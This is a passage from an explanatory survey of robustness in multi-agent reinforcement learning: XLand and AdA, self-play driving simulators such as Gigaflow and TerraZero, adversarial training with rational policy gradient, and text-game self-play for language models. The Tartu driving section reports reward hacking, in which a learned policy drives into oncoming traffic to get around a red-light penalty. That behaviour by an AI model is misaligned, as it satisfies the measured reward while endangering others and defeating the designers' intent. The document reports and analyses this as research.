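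COvolve's environment designer, GPT-5.2, is close to an adversary. It receives the code of the current policies and their weights in the mixture, with instructions to lower the mixture's score. In one driving environment, it placed a car beside the road to confuse the policy. But the equilibrium mixture is only the best defence that the existing policies can offer against the environments already in the table. Sygkounas and colleagues did not report a further search for environments that defeat the finished mixture, which would have shown how hard they were to find.

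## How did XLand train one agent on hundreds of thousands of games, and what could it do?

DeepMind's XLand project trained a single neural network on a huge family of games and then tested it on games it had never played. Earlier systems such as AlphaZero had to start training again for each new game. According to *Generally capable agents emerge from open-ended play* (2021), each agent in the final generation played about 700,000 different games in 4,000 worlds, which combined into 3.4 million distinct tasks. This took 200 billion training steps. A match lasts 900 steps, so each agent played about 220 million matches, or an average of 65 per task.

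### Worlds and goals

An XLand task combines a world, a goal for each player and the policies of the co-players. The world is a walled area of floor tiles at different heights, with ramps between some of them. Stooke and colleagues estimate that an area of nine by nine tiles allows more than 10^16 layouts. The world also contains movable cubes, spheres, pyramids and slabs. Each player sees the world in first person and carries one of two gadgets. One freezes an object in place for five seconds. The other "tags" an object or another player, which removes it for three seconds and returns it to its starting point.

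Goals are logical formulas built from simple statements about what is near, on, seeing or holding what. XLand has 212 such statements, for example "the black cube is on the blue floor". A player scores one point for every step on which its formula is true, so no score can exceed 900. One of the games is a version of rock-paper-scissors with coloured spheres, in which both players have this goal:

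(hold(me, yellow) ∧ ¬hold(opponent, yellow) ∧ ¬hold(opponent, purple))
∨ (hold(me, purple) ∧ ¬hold(opponent, purple) ∧ ¬hold(opponent, black))
∨ (hold(me, black) ∧ ¬hold(opponent, black) ∧ ¬hold(opponent, yellow))

Here ∧ means "and", ∨ means "or" and ¬ means "not". Purple beats yellow, black beats purple, and yellow beats black. Unlike in ordinary rock-paper-scissors, a player can see what the other has picked up and change its own choice.

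Stooke and colleagues also measure how competitive a game is. They list every combination of true and false for the statements in the goals and compute

competitiveness = (combinations that reward some players but not all) / (combinations that reward at least one player)

In a simple navigation game, the first player has to hold a yellow sphere and the second has to stand near a yellow pyramid.

| First player holds the sphere | Second player is near the pyramid | Who scores |
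|---|---|---|
| No | No | Nobody |
| Yes | No | First player only |
| No | Yes | Second player only |
| Yes | Yes | Both |

Three combinations reward at least one player, and two of those reward only one, so competitiveness is 2/3. In the sphere version of rock-paper-scissors, no combination rewards both players, so competitiveness is 1.

The navigation game scores as fairly competitive on this measure, even though neither player gains by getting in the other's way, because the formula counts how often their rewards differ and ignores whether one player can hurt the other.

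Randomly combined goals almost never produce a fully competitive game. Stooke and colleagues therefore wrote a search that edits a random game's goals until the game reaches a chosen level of competitiveness, and used it to spread their games evenly across all levels.

### Three tests for a training task

Most randomly generated tasks are too easy or too hard to teach an agent anything. Before training on a task, the agent therefore plays it ten times, and so does a control player that acts at random. The task has to pass three tests:

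1. The agent rarely gets a high score, so it still has something to learn.
2. The agent usually scores better than the random player, so the task isn't far beyond it.
3. The random player scores badly, so the task requires some skill.

Each test has adjustable thresholds. With Stooke and colleagues' example values, the agent must never score above 450 and must beat the random player by more than 2 points in all ten matches, and the random player must average less than 5. The scores below are invented to show how these thresholds work.

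| Proposed task | Agent's scores | Random player's average | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hold a sphere that starts nearby | 600 to 850 | 3 | Reject, too easy |
| Hold a sphere guarded by a strong rival | 0 every time | 0 | Reject, too hard |
| Stay off the red floor | 300 to 400 | 280 | Reject, no skill needed |
| Hold a sphere at the top of a ramp | 20 to 300 | 0 | Accept |

The second row matters for robustness because the filter favours opponents the agent can already score against and would exclude a perfect exploiter. If a rival stops the agent from scoring at all, the filter cannot distinguish the game from an impossible task, so the agent never trains against that rival in that game. A rival that cuts the agent's score from 400 to 50 could still pass.

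### Populations and generations

The right thresholds change as an agent improves. Stooke and colleagues adjusted them automatically with population-based training, in which several agents learn in parallel, each with its own thresholds. Every 100 million steps, the system compares the agents on a separate set of validation tasks. If one agent is clearly better than another, the system replaces the weaker agent's network, thresholds and current training tasks with those of the stronger one. It then makes small random changes to the copied settings.

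The project repeated this process for five generations. Each generation after the first spent its first four billion steps partly imitating the best agent of the previous generation, a technique called distillation. The imitation applied only while the new agent was not scoring, so it helped the agent find rewards without constraining what it did afterwards. To check whether starting again was worthwhile, Stooke and colleagues trained the fourth generation for longer, and the fifth still overtook it.

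The first two generations used a reward called self reward-play. Under the normal reward, if the goal is to have a sphere near a pyramid, an agent that has brought them together does best to leave them alone, because any further move might separate them. An agent that learns this too early stops exploring. Self reward-play rewards the agent once for bringing the objects together, then once for separating them, then once for bringing them together again. The agent is in effect playing both sides of a contest in turn, and it quickly learns to change its environment. But it doesn't learn to stay in a rewarding state, so the last three generations went back to the normal reward.

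Co-players came from a small pool that began with one player that did nothing and one that acted at random. Each generation added its best agent, so by the fifth generation the pool held six policies, none trained to find weaknesses in the others. The four learned policies behaved differently from game to game because each pursued the goal the game gave it, but nearly all the variety in XLand training came from the games and worlds. AlphaStar's league, by contrast, had many opponents but only one game.

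### Scoring without an average

A score of 300 might be excellent in one XLand game and poor in another. To make scores comparable, Stooke and colleagues divide an agent's score on a goal by the best score that known agents can guarantee:

normalised score = worst(π, g) / max over π′ of worst(π′, g)

Here worst(π, g) is policy π's average score on goal g over many worlds, against the known co-players that make that average lowest. The maximum over all mixtures of the known agents is the value of a Nash equilibrium among them. A new agent can score above 100% because it may do better than any mixture of the known ones.

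They then sort the normalised scores from lowest to highest and read off the percentiles from 0 to 50. One agent counts as better than another only if it is at least as good at every one of these percentiles and better at at least one. An example with three imaginary agents, each scored on ten tasks, shows how a plain average would hide failures.

| Agent | Normalised scores | Average | 10th percentile | Median |
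|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 on six tasks, 0 on four | 0.60 | 0 | 1.0 |
| B | 0.5 on all ten | 0.50 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| C | 1.4 on four tasks, 0 on six | 0.56 | 0 | 0 |

Agent C has a higher average than B, but B counts as better because C fails completely on most tasks. A and B can't be ranked, since B is better at the 10th percentile and A at the median. The cut-off is deliberately set at the median so that an agent gets no credit for high scores on a minority of tasks if it scores nothing on the rest.

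The measure has a worst case built in, but only over co-players that already exist.

### Results on new games

The main test paired each of 1,678 combinations of world and game with each of seven co-players, making 11,746 tasks. The training system rejected any world or game that appeared in the test, as well as any game that differed from a test game only in the colours of its objects. "Participation" in the table below is the share of tasks on which the agent scored at least one point.

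| Measure | After generation 2 | After generation 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Participation | 91% | 95% |
| 10th percentile | 23% | 82% |
| Median | 79% | 112% |

After two generations of self reward-play, the agent could earn some reward on almost every task, and later generations improved its scores. On 90% of the test tasks, the final agent reached at least 82% of the best score that the reference agents could guarantee.

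Stooke and colleagues examined the remaining 5% of tasks and concluded that even a human could not have scored on them. Most required the agent to make the co-player pick something up or stand on a particular floor, and in one task a physics error had put the object out of reach. Without these tasks, participation was 100%. That is impressive for unfamiliar games, but participation requires only one point out of a possible 900, so the percentiles are a better measure of competence.

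Removing parts of the method showed which ones mattered. In an early-generation experiment, the full method reached 84% participation after 16 billion steps. An agent without task selection or self reward-play learned nothing useful. In a later-generation experiment, the measure was the score at the 10th percentile:

- Replacing population-based training with a simple trial of eight agents cost about 20%.
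- Replacing the network's design as well cost about another 30%. The original network estimates how much each option in its goal is worth and concentrates on the most promising one.
- Removing the three-test task selection, with everything else left in place, cost about 65%.

Having an enormous space of games was therefore not enough. Much of the benefit depended on picking suitable ones.

The selected tasks also changed as the agents learned. From the third generation on, the system chose stronger co-players, more competitive games, and goals with fewer alternative ways to score. It did so because the agents had outgrown easier tasks, although it was not programmed to look for these properties.

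### Forty-two hand-made tasks

Random tasks are hard to interpret, so the team also designed 42 tasks by hand, including versions of capture the flag, hide and seek, and king of the hill. None appeared in training, and some involved situations that the task generator could not have produced. The final agent scored on 36 of the 42. It averaged 585 points, at least 65% of what a perfect player could get.

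The agent's play looked more like a set of useful habits than a plan for each game. In one task, it had to place a purple cube near both a black and a yellow cube while keeping the black and yellow cubes apart, which meant putting them in a row with purple in the middle. The agent pushed the cubes together, looked at them, and shuffled them again for most of a minute, then stopped when it happened on the right arrangement. It is not told its reward while it plays, so it had to recognise success from what it could see.

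In another task, the target was on a high floor with no ramp leading to it. The agent threw objects around until a slab landed against the ledge, then froze the slab in place and climbed it. Stooke and colleagues leave open whether the agent was looking for a way up or just throwing things around when nothing else worked. DeepMind likewise says such behaviours often appear accidental, though they occur consistently.

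The agent could also cope when its goal changed mid-match, which never happened in training. Stooke and colleagues tested this on 500 simple tasks with an inactive co-player. After the switch, the agent did almost exactly as well as a copy that started fresh with the new goal.

The six failures had recognisable causes. In one task, the agent had to cross a gap but fell in and couldn't get out. Training worlds contained no inescapable pits, so it had never needed to avoid one. Some tasks required more elaborate climbing than the agent could manage, and others required it to influence a co-player. In one of these, the co-player followed the agent everywhere, and the agent would have scored by leading it to a certain floor, but it never tried moving around to see how the co-player would react. The agent was weak at working out what another player does and using that knowledge, a skill that might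 help against an unfamiliar opponent.

Brief further training fixed that failure. Stooke and colleagues fine-tuned the agent on selected hand-made tasks for 100 million steps each, which took about 30 minutes. The table compares the fine-tuned agent with the unmodified agent and with a new agent trained for the same time, using percentages of the 900-point maximum.

| Agent | Average score |
|---|---|
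| New agent, 30 minutes of training | 9% |
| XLand agent, no further training | 39% |
| XLand agent, 30 minutes of fine-tuning | 77% |

The fine-tuned agent learned to lead its follower to the right floor. These figures support the argument that a broadly trained agent is quicker to repair, at least when the problem is a new task. However, the comparison was with an agent trained from scratch, not with an already trained specialist.

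### Learning hide and seek without playing it

The best evidence that broad training helped in competitive games came from matches between versions of the same agent. Stooke and colleagues saved 13 copies of the final agent, one for every ten billion steps of training. Each copy played hide and seek against every other, in both roles, on 1,000 worlds per pairing. The seeker scores whenever it can see the hider, and the hider scores the rest of the time.

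Later copies were generally better at both hiding and seeking. They showed little sign of the forgetting that can affect self-play, and the Nash equilibrium among the copies mostly favoured the newest. The hiders improved for a while, then the seekers, then the hiders again.

These copies had never trained against one another, so the pattern did not come from an arms race between them, although it resembles one. Hide and seek was not among the training games either. In some of those games, one player's goal was to see the other, but the other player's goal was never to stay hidden. The agents must have learned their skills from the games they did train on. Stooke and colleagues also compared the final agents of the fourth and fifth generations as seekers. The fourth-generation agent stood still once it could see the hider and did not anticipate the hider's next move. The fifth-generation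 agent kept following the hider and rarely lost sight of it.

 

The matches between copies are limited evidence of robustness. All 13 copies came from a single training run and probably shared many habits. An early copy is a weaker version of the agent, and it is not especially likely to lead a match into situations the agent handles badly.

### How hard was the agent to beat?

Normalised scores were higher on more competitive games, but they are relative to the reference agents' scores, so they don't necessarily mean that the agent was especially strong against rivals. Suppose the reference agents could guarantee 200 points in a competitive game and 700 in a navigation game, and the new agent gets 300 and 770. Its normalised scores are 150% and 110%. The higher score in the competitive game could simply mean that the reference agents were poor at it.

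The test opponents were also limited. There were only seven for thousands of new tasks, and their policies stayed fixed. One did nothing, another acted at random, and the rest were trained agents from earlier phases of the project, some of which had learned only simpler kinds of game. None had ever practised against the agent it was facing.

Stooke and colleagues don't report training an opponent to exploit the finished agent. Their results show that the agent is broadly capable on new games, but provide little evidence of its worst-case performance in any one of them.

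A hand-made task based on rock-paper-scissors suggests what such an opponent might find. The co-player always tried to hold the yellow sphere, so the best response was to pick up the purple one and keep it, but neither the fourth- nor the fifth-generation agent deliberately went for purple. The fourth-generation agent seemed to choose a sphere at random, and it scored nothing when it chose black. The fifth-generation agent did better by stealing the yellow sphere and keeping it while the co-player tried to get it back.

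Stealing the sphere is a sensible habit in many XLand games, since an object that a rival wants is often worth having. In this game, it made an easy win harder, though the agent still scored. The game was a very simple test of counter-play, because the opponent never varied and held its choice in plain view. An agent that misses the counter-move there may have trouble with a rival that hides its intentions.

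The XLand experiments did not include freezing the agent and fine-tuning a copy to beat it at hide and seek, which would have taken fairly little compute. In XLand's version of the game, exactly one player scores at every step, so whatever the copy gains, the original loses. Since 30 minutes of fine-tuning was enough to greatly improve the agent's results on many tasks, even a short run could have been informative.

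### AdA and memory across attempts

DeepMind's next XLand agent, AdA, was designed to learn while it plays. *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* adds hidden rules to the environment. For example, when certain objects touch, they may vanish and a new object may appear. In one test task, the agent has to hold a black cube, but none exists at the start. The agent must create one by bringing together the right pair of objects, and combining the wrong pair destroys the objects it needs, so the attempt fails.

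Each attempt, or trial, lasts between 10 and 40 seconds. The world then resets, but the agent keeps its memory. Suppose there are two possible pairs and nothing to show which is right. An agent without memory has a 50% chance on every trial. An agent with memory has the same chance on the first trial, but can choose correctly on every later one, because if the first pair failed, the other must be right. Over six trials, its average success rate is (0.5 + 5) / 6, or about 92%.

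The network learns this strategy on its own during training. AdA practised each task for one to six consecutive trials, and its reward was totalled across all of them. Gathering information in the first trial therefore increased its reward in later ones. Over billions of steps, training adjusted the network's weights so that it explored early, stored what it found and used it later. On new tasks, its weights stay fixed and AdA learns only through its memory.

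The agent's memory was a transformer, the type of network used in modern language models, which gave it direct access to earlier moments. The memory covered about 1,800 steps, enough for six of the longest trials. A standard recurrent network, which has to compress the past into a running summary, failed to adapt. Giving the recurrent network access to stored moments removed most of the difference between its performance and the transformer's.

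### How quickly AdA adapted

The main test used 1,000 new single-player tasks. On more than 80% of them, AdA scored higher on its last trial when it had more trials, with the largest improvement between one trial and two. On its first trial, AdA did as well as an agent trained only on single attempts, so learning to adapt did not appear to hurt its initial performance.

The researchers also compared AdA with 100 people on 30 hand-made tasks. The people first completed 23 practice tasks to learn the controls and the rules of XLand. Both improved with more trials, and AdA's scores rose at least as steeply as the people's. Comparing absolute scores is less reliable because some players reported lag. People solved a few tasks that AdA couldn't, including one that required using one object as a tool to move another, a kind of tool use that is extremely rare in XLand. AdA solved some that people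 couldn't, probably because they needed very precise control.

One experiment compared agents of the same size trained on pools of 200 million and 25 billion tasks. The larger pool raised typical scores on new tasks and raised the weaker scores, at the 20th percentile, even more. The larger of the networks tested benefited more from the extra tasks. Most such comparisons used a single training run per setting, though the researchers saw little variation between runs.

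Agents trained on up to six trials adapted for only about 13 trials before they stopped improving. Training on up to 24 trials and giving the agents a longer memory let them keep improving for more than 30 minutes.

### Adaptation without rivals

AdA never played against an opponent, so these results don't show that it could adapt to one. Its main version played alone. A second version trained on a mixture of single-player games and two-player games in which both players had the same goal. This version improved with more trials on almost 90% of its test tasks.

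Adapting to a rival is harder than adapting to AdA's hidden rules, partly because a rival can change its strategy. The rules stay the same from trial to trial, so whatever AdA learns in the first trial is still true in the sixth. A rival could lose the first two rounds with one strategy, wait for the agent to adjust, and then switch to the strategy that beats the adjustment. Training against such opponents might teach an agent to discount early evidence, but AdA's training gave it no incentive to do so.

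DeepMind has since used neural networks to generate worlds, which removes the need to program an environment like XLand. Its Genie 3 model, announced in August 2025, turns a written description into a 3D world that a person or an agent can explore for a few minutes. SIMA 2, announced that November, is an agent based on the company's Gemini language model that follows instructions in video games. DeepMind also tested it in Genie 3 worlds. These projects extend the variety of places and tasks, but DeepMind mainly tested how well agents followed instructions rather than whether they could beat opponents. When it announced Genie 3, DeepMind said that accurately simulating several independent agents in one world was still an unsolved problem.

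## What changes when the other agents are not pure opponents?

Drivers compete for gaps and right of way, but a crash is bad for everyone involved. Researchers call this a mixed-motive game because the players' interests partly conflict and partly agree. The equilibrium guarantee of two-player zero-sum games does not hold here, so a policy that plays perfectly against copies of itself can still be dangerous around other agents.

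### Conventions that strangers do not share

Suppose two cars meet on a narrow road with no markings, and each driver must keep left or right. Both drivers receive the score in the table.

| | Other car keeps left | Other car keeps right |
|---|---|---|
| **Keep left** | 1 | −1 |
| **Keep right** | −1 | 1 |

"Everyone keeps left" and "everyone keeps right" are both Nash equilibria, and both give the best possible score. But a car from a keep-left population crashes when it meets one from a keep-right population.

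Self-play settles on keeping right or keeping left by accident. If the agent's copy keeps right with probability p, then keeping right earns 2p − 1 on average and keeping left earns 1 − 2p. At p = 0.5, neither is better. If chance nudges p to 0.51, keeping right becomes slightly better, so the next update raises p and increases the advantage. Another training run may drift toward keeping left. Every run ends with a perfect score against itself, but cars from two separate runs crash half the time.

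The laser tag agents that lost most of their reward with unfamiliar partners had a similar problem. *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues, 2026) attributes it to rewards that specify too little of the desired behavior. An agent rewarded only for reaching its destination safely might learn to drive in reverse or on the wrong side of the road, because the copies it trains with learn to cope with that.

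### Gigaflow

One way to avoid private conventions is to make the copies behave differently. Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*, did this with Gigaflow, a driving simulator built at Apple. A single network with six million parameters controls up to 150 road users at once, and training varies three things:

- **Vehicles.** Sizes and handling differ, so the same network learns to move as a car, a truck, a bicycle or a pedestrian.
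- **Rewards.** Each agent gets its own random weights for reaching its goal, avoiding collisions, stopping at red lights, staying in lane and driving smoothly. Some agents drive cautiously, others tend to run red lights, and a few will drive against the traffic.
- **Maps.** Agents travel between random points on eight synthetic maps, which the simulator stretches, skews and mirrors. Mirroring turns right-hand traffic into left-hand traffic, so always keeping to one side stops working.

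Each agent knows its own reward weights but not the other agents' weights or goals, so it has to infer what they will do from their movements.

A full training run covered 1.6 billion km, or about 9,500 years of driving, in under ten days on one machine with eight graphics processors. Some skills developed late in training. In a test where road closures forced three streams of traffic to merge without lights, all the agents succeeded reliably only after the full trillion training steps.

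Cusumano-Towner and colleagues then tested the Gigaflow policy on three outside benchmarks without further training. CARLA has routes with hand-designed hazards, while nuPlan and Waymax use short scenes from recorded driving. In most of these tests, the surrounding cars follow hand-written rules. On nuPlan, the policy scored 93.8 out of 100, against 92.1 for a leading rule-based planner. On Waymax, it collided in 187 of 44,097 scenes. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues reviewed all 187 collisions and judged that the policy could have avoided five. In the others, a rule-based car made the crash unavoidable, or the scene began with a collision already under way, typically with a pedestrian.

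These results are strong evidence that self-play can prepare an agent for unfamiliar traffic, but weaker evidence that it can prepare one for difficult negotiation. Distelzweig, Janjoš and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Self-Play and Scale*, point out that following the lane and checking for collisions is nearly enough to do well on the standard nuPlan test. The CARLA roads were also not entirely new, since Gigaflow's training maps came from CARLA.

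Gigaflow's policy averaged 17.5 years of driving between incidents in simulations where copies of it controlled all the traffic and the rewards were set to put safety first. The figure therefore measures how safely the policy drives among copies of itself.

### One real city

In *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026) followed much of Gigaflow's method, including the randomised vehicles and rewards, but trained on a map of Tartu, Estonia, where they hope to deploy the system. They trained two kinds of network, one of them a transformer, and both performed much worse than Gigaflow.

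| | Gigaflow | Tartu, Deep Sets network | Tartu, transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated driving | 9,500 years | 630 years | 57 years |
| Network parameters | 6 million | 0.6 million | 0.6 million |
| CARLA, standard test routes | 93 | 30 | 29 |
| CARLA, longest routes | 92 | 18 | 23 |
| Waymax | 99.2 | 93.6 | 96.4 |

Tartu's map has 436 km of lanes, compared with 136 km across Gigaflow's eight maps before distortion, so the use of a single city may not explain the result. The Tartu networks were a tenth the size of Gigaflow's and had far less training.

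Some of the failures came from the rewards. The CARLA simulator represents a red light as a line across the lane entering the junction and penalises any car that crosses it. The transformer policy sometimes avoided the penalty by swinging into the oncoming lane and driving around the end of the line. This reward hacking, which means earning reward in a way the designers did not intend, accounted for about 16% of the 110 red-light violations that Sisask and colleagues reviewed. Most of the rest arose because CARLA also penalises a car that has crossed the line but not fully entered the junction when the light changes.

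The policy also ignored stop signs when nobody was coming, because it had never received a reward for stopping at them. In 14% of 117 stop-sign violations, it failed to give way and created a dangerous situation.

Other failures look like private conventions. Sisask and colleagues staged 63 encounters between two copies of the policy, one on a main road and the other on a side road with a give-way line. The cars never collided, but in 59% of the encounters the car on the main road gave way. Hiding the line changed who yielded in only one case. The policy had evidently learned to decide who yields from position and speed, which works as long as both cars do it. A human on the main road would expect to go first, and might not brake for a car pulling out of the side road.

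On CARLA, the policy sometimes pulled out to pass a vehicle while another was approaching. Both cars braked, and then neither moved. Sisask and colleagues conclude that their policies rely too heavily on other vehicles to cooperate.

The randomised rewards changed how the agents drove. Cars with a collision weight below 0.1, on a scale from 0 to 1, were involved in 49% of collisions between vehicles, although only about 19% of random pairs would include such a car. The policies therefore had practice with careless drivers but still learned habits that failed with CARLA's traffic.

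### Manufactured hazards

Gigaflow's agents vary in driving style, but they all use the same learned policy. *TerraZero* (Wu, Rangesh and colleagues, 2026) adds road users that run on different rules. It fills real road maps with randomly generated construction zones, crashed vehicles, jaywalkers and rule-based drivers, some of which change style partway through an episode. The learning agents also have random rewards and handling, as in Gigaflow.

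TerraZero scored 94.2 on the standard nuPlan test, slightly above Gigaflow. Wu and colleagues also tested it on InterPlan, a set of 80 harder scenes with roadworks, accidents and heavy traffic, for which Gigaflow has no reported score. TerraZero scored 70.9, the best earlier planner 63.7, and a plain self-play policy 42.1. TerraZero had not seen these exact scenes in training, but Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the hazards resemble the ones they had generated to train it.

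Wu and colleagues also trained five policies on different sets of maps and tested each on all the others. The choice of training maps made little difference, with average safety scores ranging from 0.722 to 0.740. A policy trained on five synthetic towns scored within 0.018 of the best, even though others had trained on hundreds of thousands of real scenes. Policies trained only on right-hand traffic also drove well in Singapore, where traffic keeps left.

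Gigaflow, TerraZero and the Tartu policies receive the positions and speeds of nearby objects as numbers. *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026) extends self-play to policies that work from images. Each step of experience takes much more compute with images, so the method replaces reinforcement learning with DAgger, in which the agent drives and a teacher supplies the action the agent should have taken in each situation it reaches.

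### Variety or sheer scale?

Gigaflow combined enormous variety and scale, so its success does not show which mattered more. Wu and colleagues credit randomisation for TerraZero's ability to drive in new places, but all five policies in their transfer test used it, so the test does not show how a policy would do without it. The test does suggest that more maps add little when randomisation is already in place.

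Distelzweig and colleagues come closest to isolating the effect of scale. They trained policies by self-play for up to 100 billion steps without randomising the rewards, and tested them at intervals in 1,000 scenes chosen for heavy interaction. The policy with the simplest reward caused almost no collisions when driving among copies of itself. Its collision rate was about ten times higher among cars using the Intelligent Driver Model, a standard set of rules for following the vehicle ahead, and did not fall steadily with training. The gap was even wider for a policy trained with a more detailed reward.

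Their overall scores are weaker evidence of overfitting. When rule-based traffic replaced self-play traffic, the self-play policy's score fell by 24%, from 59.5 to 45.1. But the scores of three planners that had never trained by self-play also fell, by between 17% and 27%, so the rule-based traffic was probably harder for all of them. The collision results are stronger evidence because more training should have narrowed the gap if scale were enough. However, Gigaflow trained for ten times as many steps, and Distelzweig and colleagues did not test whether training a matching policy with randomised rewards would close the gap.

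Wei, Wu and colleagues (*CounterPlay*, 2026) started from a driving policy that had already trained for 100 billion steps, and found that further self-play mostly repeated the same failures. Usually the car kept giving way, or sat in a deadlock until time ran out. Their method returns to a point before the failure and replays the scene with the same policy driving more cautiously or more aggressively. If a new style completes the trip without causing additional or earlier accidents for other vehicles, and succeeds again with fresh random draws, the policy learns to imitate it. After one billion extra steps, the policy achieved the best scores on Distelzweig and colleagues' benchmark in all eight kinds of traffic. Continued self-play did not achieve the same balance of safety and completed trips. Here a small amount of well-chosen variety helped more than extra scale, though the method also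 benefits from concentrating on known failures.

Co-players that learn may not always be necessary. *DriveZero* (2026) compared a policy that controlled one car with self-play versions that also controlled up to ten of the cars around it. The self-play versions had no consistent advantage, even with twice as many training updates.

Cornelisse and colleagues, however, found that the choice of co-players mattered. They trained some agents among recordings of human drivers, which follow a fixed path whatever the agent does. These agents caused collisions in 0.2–0.3% of tests with such recordings, but in 0.8–1.2% of tests among copies of themselves.

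None of these experiments varies the amount of randomisation while holding the network, maps and number of training steps fixed. Together they suggest that scale alone is not enough, but they don't show how much of Gigaflow's robustness came from variety.

### A little human data

Another way to choose between conventions is to copy the one people already use. Cornelisse and colleagues first trained a small model to imitate human drivers, then froze it and used it as an anchor during self-play:

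training loss = self-play loss + λ × KL(human model, agent)

As in regularised self-play, the KL term pulls the agent towards a reference policy, here the human model, and λ sets how strongly. The agent still learns mainly from simulated driving.

The narrow-road game shows why a weak anchor can have a large effect. Suppose the human model keeps right 90% of the time. When the agent is undecided, the game gives it no reason to prefer either side, so even a slight pull from the anchor tips it towards the right. Self-play then strengthens the habit until the two forces balance:

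2(2p − 1) + λ(0.9/p − 0.1/(1 − p)) = 0

The first term reflects the game's payoffs, and the second draws the agent toward the anchor, which is the human model. The agent ends up keeping left in about 0.5% of encounters with λ = 0.1 and about 3.6% with λ = 1, because a stronger anchor also makes it copy more of the human model's mistakes.

Cornelisse and colleagues trained each agent for 20 billion steps, or about 63 years of driving, then tested it among recorded human drivers in 10,000 new scenes.

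| Human data used | Collisions caused by the agent | Left the road | Trips completed safely |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.1% | 0.6% | 96.7% |
| 10 minutes | 1.4% | 1.4% | 94.1% |
| 30 minutes | 0.7% | 1.4% | 96.8% |
| 3 hours | 0.6% | 1.2% | 97.3% |
| 30 hours | 0.8% | 1.1% | 97.6% |

Half an hour of human driving cut the number of collisions the agent caused by two thirds, and the remaining collisions tended to be less severe. In a separate analysis, the share of collisions above 15 mph fell from 23.3% to 2.0%.

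But the agent also left the road about twice as often, so the share of trips completed safely hardly changed. Ten minutes of data lowered that share. The anchored agents also averaged 6.4 seconds per scene instead of 3.8, partly because they kept larger gaps and gave way more. Whether this slower driving is a drawback depends on the goal, since the faster agents were cutting in on other traffic.

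The comparison may somewhat overstate the benefit of human data. The agent without an anchor was rewarded only for arriving safely, whereas Gigaflow's detailed rewards already discourage much of the strange driving. The recorded drivers also can't react to the agent, so the test measures whether it fits in with what people did, but not how they would have responded to it.

*SPACeR* (2025) uses a much larger model of human driving as its anchor. In a comparison by Wu and colleagues, it scored 0.741 for vehicle realism, while TerraZero scored 0.740 without any human driving data. For pedestrians and cyclists, SPACeR scored 0.729 and TerraZero 0.688. Human data may therefore help most where designers find it hard to specify normal behaviour.

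### When an adversary sabotages the game

In a zero-sum game, training against an adversary is a natural way to find and fix weaknesses. The adversary can lower the victim's score only by raising its own, so every successful attack is also good play. In a mixed-motive game such as driving, an adversary rewarded for hurting the victim can ram the victim's car. The crash hurts both sides, and the victim may have had no way to prevent it.

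Lauffer, Shah and colleagues (2025) call this self-sabotage in *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient*. The table shows a cooperative game based on their example. The victim picks a row, the adversary picks a column, and both receive the same score.

| | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| **B** | 0 | 1 | −1 |

An adversary that minimizes the victim's score always plays E. The victim then gets −1 whether it plays A or B, so it has no reason to change and learns nothing.

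Lauffer and colleagues add the condition that the adversary's policy must be a best response to some policy the victim could play. This rules out E, which always earns −1. If the victim plays A with probability p, C earns p and D earns 1 − p, so at least one of them earns 0.5 or more.

The adversary can now harm the victim only by acting like a rational partner who expects the victim to play differently. If the victim always plays A, the adversary plays D, which would be right if the victim were playing B. The victim scores 0 and so has a reason to play B more often. If the victim plays A with probability p, the adversary can limit the victim's average score to the smaller of p and 1 − p. This limit is highest when p is one half, so the victim learns to play A and B equally often and scores 0.5 on average against any rational partner.

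The even mixture is robust, but with a partner known to play C, always playing A would earn 1, twice as much as the mixture.

Checking whether a neural network's policy is a best response to anything would be very difficult. Rational policy gradient gets around this by adding a third agent, called the manipulator:

1. The adversary practises with the manipulator in a separate copy of the game and tries only to earn as much reward as it can.
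2. The adversary then plays the victim, and the method records how badly the victim does.
3. The manipulator adjusts its own play so that the adversary's next round of learning will produce a policy that is worse for the victim.
4. The victim, if it is still learning, trains to do well against the adversary.

In the example, the manipulator would play B, the adversary would learn to answer with D, and a victim that always plays A would score 0. The manipulator must calculate how changing its own behaviour would alter what the adversary learns, which makes each update more complicated than in ordinary training. It is discarded after training.

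The manipulator could also exploit a loophole by training the adversary only in situations unlike those it will face with the victim, which would make the adversary useless. Lauffer and colleagues therefore also give the adversary a small amount of ordinary practice with the victim, in which it again tries to earn reward.

Five algorithms built on this idea were tested in four main environments. They avoided self-sabotage, found flaws in trained agents, and produced agents that coped better with different partners than agents trained with existing methods. In zero-sum games the new condition changes nothing, because the most damaging attack on the victim is already a best response to the victim.

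Whether an action counts as sabotage depends on the agent's rewards. A driver who forces their way into a junction is acting rationally if they expect others to brake. The condition would therefore allow an adversary to drive that way, and a self-driving car should be ready for it. Ramming is irrational for a driver who wants to arrive safely, but it could be rational for a Gigaflow agent whose rewards barely penalize collisions. Before using the method to test a driving policy, designers would have to decide which motives other drivers could plausibly have.

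## Do language models become more robust by playing many games?

Language models wrote the policies in *Foundation Model Self-Play* and the environments in COvolve, but they can also play the games themselves. Researchers who train them on games mostly want to improve the models' general reasoning, and they measure success with questions in mathematics, science and logic. There is much less evidence on whether the trained models are also harder to beat.

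### Self-play in text

*SPIRAL* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) trained language models on games played entirely in text. A program describes the position in words, the model writes out its reasoning followed by a move, and the program updates the game. The same network plays both sides, and its instructions specify which side it is on. The winning side receives 1 and the losing side −1, or both receive 0 for a draw. Training then makes the winner's reasoning and moves more likely and the loser's less likely.

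The two seats are often unequal. The first player has an advantage in tic-tac-toe, for example, so a win from that seat is weaker evidence of good reasoning. SPIRAL therefore keeps a running average of past results, b, for each game and seat, and trains on

advantage = result − b

Suppose the first player wins 70% of games and loses the rest. Then b is 0.4 for the first player and −0.4 for the second, so a win counts as 0.6 for the first player and 1.4 for the second.

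Without this baseline, training was so unstable that the model stopped reasoning. Its written reasoning shrank from about 2,000 characters to almost none, and it answered with a bare move such as "bet". Its score on general reasoning tests fell from 44% to 40%. With the baseline, the reasoning stayed at 1,300 to 1,500 characters and the score rose from 40% to 47%. (Liu and colleagues date the collapse to within 100 updates in one place and after 200 in another.)

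### What three games taught

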